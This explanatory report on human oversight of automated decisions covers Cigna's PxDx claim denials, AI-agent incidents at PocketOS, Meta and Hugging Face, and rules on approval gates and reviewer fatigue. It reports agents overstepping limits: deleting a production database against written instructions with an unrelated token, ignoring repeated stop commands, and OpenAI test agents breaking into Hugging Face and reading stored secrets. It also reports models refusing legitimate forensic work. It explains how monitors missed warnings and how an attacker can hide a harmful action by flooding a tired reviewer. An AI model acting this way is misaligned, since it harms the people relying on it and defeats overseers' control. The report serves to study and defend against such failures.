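ProPublica took the 1.2-second average from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, but did not publish the calculation. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Cigna's dashboards for the same two months, which gave each type of task a "handle time", such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while Debby Day, a former medical director, said it was the most they were supposed to take. If the 1.2 seconds is also a handle time, it may be a standard figure rather than a measurement of each click. Cigna told the reporters that their copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, but would not say how.

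The exact average matters little, because even 12 seconds, ten times the 1.2-second figure, would not be long enough to read a patient's file. An average of 1.2 seconds is the same as one minute for a batch of 50 claims, and the former doctor's account implies only a fifth of a second per claim.

The table shows how much work 300,000 reviews would take at different speeds, assuming each doctor worked 40 eight-hour days, or 320 hours, in the two months.

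| Time per claim | Total doctor-hours | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 16 |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 | 78 |

Cigna shared its dashboard with more than 70 medical directors. If 70 of them had spent five minutes on each claim, the review load would have been about 1.1, so the queue would have grown even if they had done no other work. Slower software would not have helped, because the same number of denials would still have reached them.

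### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded that PxDx is a simple way to pay doctors faster and involves neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In a longer statement, Cigna said the process covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically approves 94% of those claims. It said the denials make up less than 1% of all the claims it handles and do not stop anyone from getting care, because they come after treatment. Cigna also said that doctors in its network should not pass the cost on to patients, and that its clients, such as employers, receive the savings.

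Some of this is persuasive. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims in those two months, the software approved another 4.7 million, and few patients would want a doctor to check those approvals first. Cigna also points out that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, which is probably quicker than any review when the mismatch is a clerical error. Resubmitting might even have worked for van Terheyden once the test had confirmed his deficiency.

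But the reply does not settle whether anyone reviewed the denials, which does not depend on whether the software counts as an algorithm. Cigna states that its medical directors review claims when the codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of PxDx, told ProPublica that these claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

### The litigation

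Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, since they were the ones using PxDx. The judge found that the plans' wording did not support a reading in which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot even oversee the algorithm.

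At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, so those three could not challenge it. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to decide whether certain services were medically necessary, but still denied that it was an algorithm.

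By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to keep filing arguments until March 2027 about whether the case can cover a larger group of patients. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials ProPublica examined. Other patients are suing over PxDx in Connecticut.

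### Laws that test the quality of review

European data protection law would treat a case like this differently depending on whether a person really made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents, but it needs safeguards, which usually include the right to have a person look at the case. Under European regulators' guidance on the article, token human review does not count as involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

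In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some scores that one company produces and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor credit score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation of her score, since the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

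The same reasoning fits a doctor who signs whatever the software has marked for denial. It is harder to apply when a reviewer reads every file and agrees with the software 98% of the time, because the reviewer might be deferring to the software, or the software might be right that often. The court did not set a percentage.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations have to consider how far profiling determined the result, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more fully automated decisions, provided people can challenge them and get human intervention. But it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as diagnoses, so whether a human was meaningfully involved would matter a great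 deal for a system like PxDx.

California already required a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. A law in force since January 2025 also bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Software that helps with such decisions must take account of the patient's medical history and circumstances. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing that code-matching software isn't AI.

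Other states have chosen different wording, which could change the result for a system like PxDx:

- Nebraska forbids insurers to use an AI-based algorithm as the *sole* basis for a denial. Simple code-matching may not qualify as AI, and an insurer could argue that a doctor's signature supplies a second basis.
- Texas forbids an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly", which seems to cover software that selects claims for a doctor to sign.
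- Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

Arizona's rule is the closest to what the Cigna patients say they were promised. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law governs those plans. None of these European or U.S. laws sets a minimum review time.

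### Would a minimum review time work?

A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, because an auditor could check it from timestamps. A minimum of five minutes per claim would also have made PxDx denials so expensive that Cigna might have gone back to paying many of the claims.

However, a doctor could open 50 files at once, wait five minutes and sign them all, an average of six seconds each. A regulator could require doctors to open files one at a time, but they could still answer emails until the timer ran out. People tend to stop reading when they face thousands of nearly identical cases or have to approve an AI agent's every step, and a timer does little to change that.

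A single minimum review time also suits few cases. A doctor might need 30 seconds to spot a wrong code and an hour to judge a request for cancer treatment. Managers could easily turn a five-minute minimum into a target. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that colleagues complained they could not do good work in the four minutes Cigna allotted for some requests. Cigna put her on an improvement plan because she cleared too few cases, and said it was helping her meet basic standards.

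Review times are more useful as a warning sign. An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that nobody read the files, so a regulator could investigate any insurer with very short times. It could do this without treating longer times as proof of compliance, since even a five-minute average is weak evidence that the files were read.

Seeded test cases measure attention more directly. An auditor secretly adds clearly wrong denials to the queue and counts how many the doctor catches. If a careful doctor catches 90% of them, the chance of that doctor missing five in a row is one in 100,000, so a doctor who misses all five is almost certainly not reading. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into luggage X-rays. The method works only if the test cases look real, and it cannot show whether doctors would catch mistakes of a kind the auditor did not think of.

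An auditor can check override rates, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject, without using fake cases. If 2% of the recommended denials are wrong, a doctor who reviews 10,000 should reject about 200, and a doctor who rejects none is probably not checking. But the auditor has to know the software's error rate, which requires a careful second review of a random sample. Without that review, doctors could produce a plausible override rate by rejecting one in fifty denials at random. Day said she had asked how often patients got the medical directors' decisions overturned on appeal, and that nobody would tell her.

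Workload caps limit how many claims a doctor can decide in a day. At five minutes each, a doctor can review 96 claims in eight hours. The medical director who rejected 121,000 claims averaged about 3,000 a day, so a cap of 96 would have stopped the signing within the first morning, possibly within the first minute. A cap doesn't guarantee that doctors read the files, but it removes the main reason not to. The rule must also cover claims that nobody has reached. Leaving them in the queue delays payment to patients and their doctors. If the insurer must pay any claim it hasn't reviewed within 30 days, it has a reason to hire enough doctors or to stop sending them claims that aren't worth reviewing.

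A workload cap combined with seeded tests would probably work best, since the cap gives doctors time to read and the tests show whether they do. Auditors could then use review times and override rates to help decide where to look.

### Why a right to appeal is not enough

Patients could appeal PxDx denials, and van Terheyden eventually won. But Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal, which would be 15,000 appeals for 300,000 denials. Suppose 60,000 of the denials were wrong. Even if all 15,000 appeals came from those patients and succeeded, 45,000 wrong denials would remain.

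Appeal rates are low elsewhere too. In Cigna's private plans for Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, patients appealed about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance. About 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about 16% of the refusals. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered.

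The 80% success rate does not show that 80% of refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The rate also comes from requests to approve treatment in advance, where patients have more at stake than a bill for a blood test. A low appeal rate is just as hard to interpret. Some patients may have accepted a correct denial, and others may never have received a bill because their doctor absorbed the cost. But some probably paid a few hundred dollars because an appeal was too much trouble, since even Van Terheyden, a doctor, needed two appeals.

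An insurer or regulator could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of denials, which does not depend on patients to complain. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points. At five minutes per denial, the review would take one doctor about 33 hours. If many were wrong, the insurer could review the rest and pay what it owed, because a refused payment, unlike a missile launch, can still be corrected months later.

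## Two AI agent incidents: nine seconds and several days

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were active for four and a half days, and OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until a week after the break-in ended.

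### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS used the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It found a login credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane says PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.

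The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so a single command deleted both. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action, but an engineer in a hurry could easily have made the same guess.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, which got its customers working again but left large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.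 Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

The data came back on Sunday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Cooper said his team restored it 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Cooper must have been counting from a later conversation, because Crane's first post already quotes a reply from him. So the recovery was quick, and PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting to find out whether it was possible.

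### The delay that the command skipped

Railway already had a safeguard against accidental deletion, which Abdelwahab described before the incident in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume through Railway's web dashboard, Railway checks that the person is an administrator and asks for a second login step if the account has one. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators, who can cancel it before then.

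The agent sent the command through Railway's API, the interface other programs use to give Railway instructions, rather than through the dashboard. Deletion through the API took effect immediately, "with no way to undo it", as Abdelwahab acknowledged after the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

Railway's staff knew about this difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes, picked the wrong one and lost a production database. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer, antjanlaban (2026), asked whether Railway could recover it. An employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The customer's post does not mention an AI agent. Deleting the wrong volume this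 way loses the same data whether the choice took ten minutes or nine seconds.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the deletion of backups. It explained that it keeps separate off-site backups in case of disaster, and that the agent's command had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. This is hard to reconcile with what the employee had told the other customer. The most likely explanation is that customers could not undo a deletion themselves, but Railway's engineers sometimes could. Crane could not take this into account, because for more than a day nobody at Railway could tell him about it.

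With the delay in place, Crane would have had almost 48 hours left when he first contacted Railway, and could have cancelled the deletion himself. Slowing down the agent would have helped much less. If it had taken nine minutes to run the same command, the result would have been the same unless someone happened to be watching.

A delay works only if somebody notices the pending deletion. If the database keeps running for those 48 hours, the email to administrators may be the only sign of trouble, and they could overlook it as Knight Capital's staff overlooked theirs. But a small company like PocketOS probably deletes volumes rarely, so the email would at least be unusual.

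Crane wanted a different safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own. His examples include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message. An agent can type a name, so the text message is the better suggestion, provided the agent can't read the phone's messages. Either a delay or a working confirmation on this one command would probably have saved the database without slowing the agent's other work.

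PocketOS had instructed the agent in writing not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless the user asked for them, but the agent ran one anyway. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice and that the systems that carry out commands have to enforce the limits.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had a similar experience with her email. She had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. Goldman (2026) reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and Yue explained that the software condensed its record of the conversation to make room and lost her original instruction.

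In her screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, she asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it at 6:02 and 6:03 to stop. It kept deleting emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to a summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

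Yue noticed the problem early and knew what she wanted to do, so detection time and decision time were both short. Stopping time was long because from her phone she could only send the agent more messages, and it did not act on them. A kill switch that worked from the phone could have ended the deletions at 6:01.

### From the first warnings to the discovery

The July incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to see what the models could do without them. The agents searched online for the test's answers and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the activity, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part.

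The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
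| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, staff find that someone has taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 9 to 13 July | The agents carry out about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
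| 19 July | A new alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare their findings and make the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to be related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials.

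The agents also remained active inside OpenAI's own network until 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. Axios reports that they were able to read 956 stored secrets there. OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed the company.

### Could people have kept up?

Hugging Face dates the first recovered action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July, which is 107 hours and 46 minutes. The 17,600 actions over that time averaged about 2.7 a minute, compared with nearly 90,000 trades a minute for Knight's trading software.

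At 30 seconds per action, reviewing all 17,600 actions would take one person about 147 hours. One person working without sleep could not have kept up, but two people on duty at all times could have, with a review load of about 0.68. The work would have been uneven from day to day, as the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show.

| Day | Recovered actions | Hours of review at 30 seconds each | Reviewers needed at any one time |
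|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 31 | 2 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 64 | 3 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 32 | 2 |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 9 | 1 |

The 30-second assumption is optimistic because some of the commands were deliberately hard to read. If each review took five minutes, the work would have kept about 14 people busy around the clock. Nobody could have watched all the actions live, because some took place on other companies' machines. Hugging Face learned about those from records it recovered while stopping the attack.

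Reading the actions one at a time might not have revealed much anyway. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed. A failed request looks like an ordinary error unless the reviewer also sees the several thousand others.

### Speed, volume or unconnected warnings

At OpenAI, the delay happened mainly because people did not connect the warnings or act on them, and the agents' speed did not force any of their decisions. The first sighting came about six weeks before the break-in. When the internal service failed in early July, the leaders responsible for such incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The alert on 27 June did reach people who could have stopped the test. They investigated, found the source and let the test continue, 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

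Something similar happened at Hugging Face over a shorter period. According to noze, several of its security tools detected signs of the intrusion, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that each of the early probes fell below staff's threshold for escalation.

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The busiest day, 11 July, was a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

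Speed mattered more at Hugging Face than at OpenAI. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several parts of its network the next day. Hugging Face argues that AI agents let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster. If the agents had worked ten times more slowly, the same actions would have taken about 45 days, and a two-day response might have contained most of the damage. OpenAI would have gained the same extra time, but it had already gone six weeks without connecting its warnings.

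The volume of evidence seems to have mattered mainly afterwards, when Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done. It may also have helped hide the important signals among failed attempts, although someone did investigate the 27 June alert and it still led nowhere.

The last delay, between 16 and 20 July, had a different cause. Each company held only part of the evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and said that the name of an OpenAI server had come up in its own investigation. Faster monitoring at either company would not have revealed the other's records. But Hugging Face had said publicly on 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous agent system that appeared to use security-research software. OpenAI was running security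 tests on agents at the time, and some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, so it could perhaps have asked Hugging Face a better question when it got in touch on 17 July.

### Safeguards at the agents' own speed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards "that operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its main example is software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and alerts staff to dangerous plans. OpenAI already had monitors of this kind but did not run them on these tests. It says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

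This is good evidence for monitoring every test, but it does not show that the response had to be automatic. Software has to read the output because one model can write far more than a person can follow. But with a day's warning, people would have had plenty of time to decide whether to stop the test.

OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts relies on people in this way. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, the agents would have taken about 80 actions at July's average rate, or about 160 at the busiest day's rate. Even the larger number is less than 1% of the total. The rule also avoids Knight's mistake of looking for the cause while the system keeps running.

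The new rule might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The staff on call did find out where the activity came from, and they could still have decided that the alert was false, because a test that is supposed to involve hacking is an obvious innocent explanation for signs of hacking.

OpenAI's longer-term goal is to shut down severe cases automatically. That seems reasonable for an internal test, because a mistaken shutdown only wastes some computing time and staff can restart the test, whereas stolen credentials may let the agents into another system within minutes. But the shutdown system would itself need protection, because the secrets the agents could read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

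A 30-minute rule would not have helped PocketOS, where the harm was complete after nine seconds. But this case didn't require a fast safeguard, because Railway could respond by delaying such deletions for two days, giving people time to cancel them.

### Hugging Face's use of AI

Hugging Face used AI both to find the intrusion and to reconstruct it. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model separates real warnings from routine noise in its security data, and the attack came to light when the system linked several signals. Staff then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline and list the stolen credentials. This took hours instead of the usual days. One person reading at 30 seconds per event would have needed about 18 eight-hour days.

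Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it, since a safeguard that blocks investigators slows their response.

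The records were also full of misleading material. SANS mentions long passages of the agents' own commentary and test code that resembled malicious software. An investigator who believed all of it would have greatly overestimated the damage, so the AI had to read quickly and also separate real effects from false leads.

It could not identify the attacker from Hugging Face's records alone. When the company published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after the attack ended, it still did not know which model had powered the agents.

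## Controls on AI agents: approvals, limits, delays and monitors

PocketOS would probably have kept its database if one command had needed a person's approval. Requiring approval would have helped much less with OpenAI's agents, because most of their 17,600 recovered actions looked like ordinary errors when viewed one at a time. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to choose which actions should wait for a person, and how to guard against mistakes in the rest. Singapore, China and the EU have published rules or guidance relevant to this choice, but none of them makes speed the trigger for human approval.

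### What triggers human approval

The most detailed official list comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In the June update of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the agency suggests requiring approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
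- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; and
- anything beyond a limit the user has set, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA warns that agents decide so quickly that overseers may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. It suggests rate limits, and alerts when an agent calls the same tool too many times in a given period. So IMDA treats speed as a reason to add automatic controls rather than to ask for human approval. This is sensible, because asking a person to approve every fast action would only create a queue.

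The list alone could still create a queue. If sending any message counts as irreversible, an agent that sends 80 routine emails a day needs 80 approvals a day. Companies can depart from the list because it is guidance, not law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of the first version in January, describes the framework's measures as recommendations.

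China published its own document on 8 May 2026. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. The clause does not mention speed or reversibility, or assign any particular decision to one of these categories. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official attributes the risks of agents to their high autonomy and extensive permissions.

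It is hard for users to keep the final say when an agent acts alone and nobody can undo the result. Once an agent has sent a payment that the bank can't recall, the user can no longer decide whether to make it. The right to the final say would be most meaningful if agents acted alone only where the user could still cancel or reverse the result, but the clause does not require this.

The Chinese document also has limited legal force. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it a set of guidelines from three government agencies, and the lawyer Maggie Meng calls it a policy document in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives*. China has no single AI law. Its binding AI rules are mostly administrative measures on particular technologies, such as the measures on AI companions that took effect in July 2026, according to Legal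 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. A company that ignored the three levels would probably face penalties only if it also broke one of those rules. Regulators may be stricter in sensitive sectors, where the guidelines provide for registration, testing and product recalls.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding and requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, with measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Apart from the two-person check on biometric matches, it doesn't list actions that need approval. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers under the Act should be able to spot anomalies, resist relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or reverse it.

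Many agents fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that whether an agent is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that books meeting rooms probably is not. The duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The paper also finds the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

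### Approval gates

An approval gate pauses an agent before it acts, shows a person the proposed action, and lets the agent continue only if the person agrees. It restores the chance to prevent harm, which matters most when the harm would be irreversible.

IMDA describes how the technology company Tencent built approvals into CodeBuddy, its coding agent. CodeBuddy can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. Approval to run a system command can be permanent for a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later command of the same kind looks suspicious. Users can loosen these settings for low-risk projects.

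Approval gates can be in the wrong place. The PocketOS agent found its access token by reading an unrelated file, which seems a harmless action. Requiring approval for every file read would have produced far too many requests, so keeping the token out of the agent's reach would have been better protection.

The person approving also needs accurate information. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. These explanations help only if they are right. If the PocketOS agent had asked for consent, it might have described the action as "delete a test volume", and a busy founder might well have agreed. A better request would have used facts from the cloud provider, such as the volume's name and whether customers were using it.

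Many companies already interrupt their agents often, but frequent interruption does not ensure good review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, in which participants felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have revealed them.

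### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by damaging the abilities that overseeing agents requires. The damage comes from approval fatigue, the habit of approving by reflex after too many requests, and, in the longer term, from loss of skill.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which a better machine leaves its operator with less practice, even though the rare cases it can't handle are usually the hard ones. Mitchell and colleagues report signs of the same pattern among experienced software developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

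They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves everything teaches the agent that its plans are good. Training might then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. That difference is real but doesn't show that the decline is permanent. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from developers' own accounts. It supports the claim about fatigue better than the claim about lasting loss of skill in people who supervise agents, which researchers have had little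 time to study.

Their remedies include breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. Employers can also plant known errors, such as wrong denials in an insurer's queue, and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject actions and how quickly they respond. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reading.

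### When more approvals make a system less safe

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated what happens when an agent's requests tire the reviewer. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately hard to judge. A language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to the reviewer.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th request. Turan then varied the share of actions that went to the reviewer.

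| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending every action to the reviewer is worse than letting some run without review, because fatigue makes the reviewer miss more dangerous actions than the extra reviews catch.

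Turan built the fatigue into the model, so the results are not evidence that real people tire at this rate. They illustrate what would happen if people tire at all steeply, and Turan presents them as a reason to run a study with human reviewers. The percentages mean little because the actions were unusually difficult and the simulated reviewer never recovers.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a cautious policy sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25. The harmful action got through 40% of the time when 50 harmless actions came before it. When the policy sent only 26% of routine actions for review, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

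Sorting the actions by risk is difficult. Turan had a language model label 125 actions three times, each time in the role of a different reviewer. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Human reviewers might agree more, but a company cannot assume that "risky" has one meaning, so it has to decide how much risk it will accept.

### Keeping agents within reviewers' capacity

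*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the same limit on review load to AI output. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. This evidence comes from real reviewers rather than a simulation like Turan's, but it concerns time pressure, not fatigue.

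An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 600 cases, that is 235 reviews compared with 178.

If the review load rises above 1, a company can hire reviewers, send them fewer actions or slow the agents down. It could slow them automatically by limiting new work when the review queue gets long. Suppose a reviewer handles 30 requests an hour, and agents can't start more work that needs consent once 15 requests are waiting. The longest wait is then about half an hour, however fast the agents are. Work that doesn't need consent can continue.

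IMDA recommends something close to this for emergencies. If no supervisor is available, the system should refuse the action by default, and a serious alert may justify pausing the agent until someone has looked at it. Turan's approach instead lets more actions run when the reviewer is overloaded. Pausing is safer when a delay does little harm, as with most office work. With pausing, an attacker who sends a flood of requests would also stop the agents instead of slipping a harmful action past a tired reviewer. But a company that loses money during every pause will be tempted to raise the limit or tell reviewers to hurry.

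### Limits set in advance

Pre-authorised limits let an agent act without asking as long as it stays within bounds a person has set. They are the equivalent of a trading firm's pre-trade limits.

IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against these limits and blocks anything outside them. The agent receives reference codes in place of salaries and bank details, so it can't leak that data.

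A ceiling on total pay doesn't catch mistakes that keep the total within it. If base salaries come to $1 million and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay by up to $50,000 without exceeding the ceiling. It could also swap two employees' pay without changing the total. Catching the swap would require a separate limit for each employee.

Software has to enforce the limits, because an agent might not follow its instructions, as both PocketOS and Summer Yue found. IMDA therefore prefers blocking a tool to telling an agent not to use it. It also advises against letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule wouldn't have helped PocketOS, because its founder was entitled to delete the database, though the agent needed much less access than he had.

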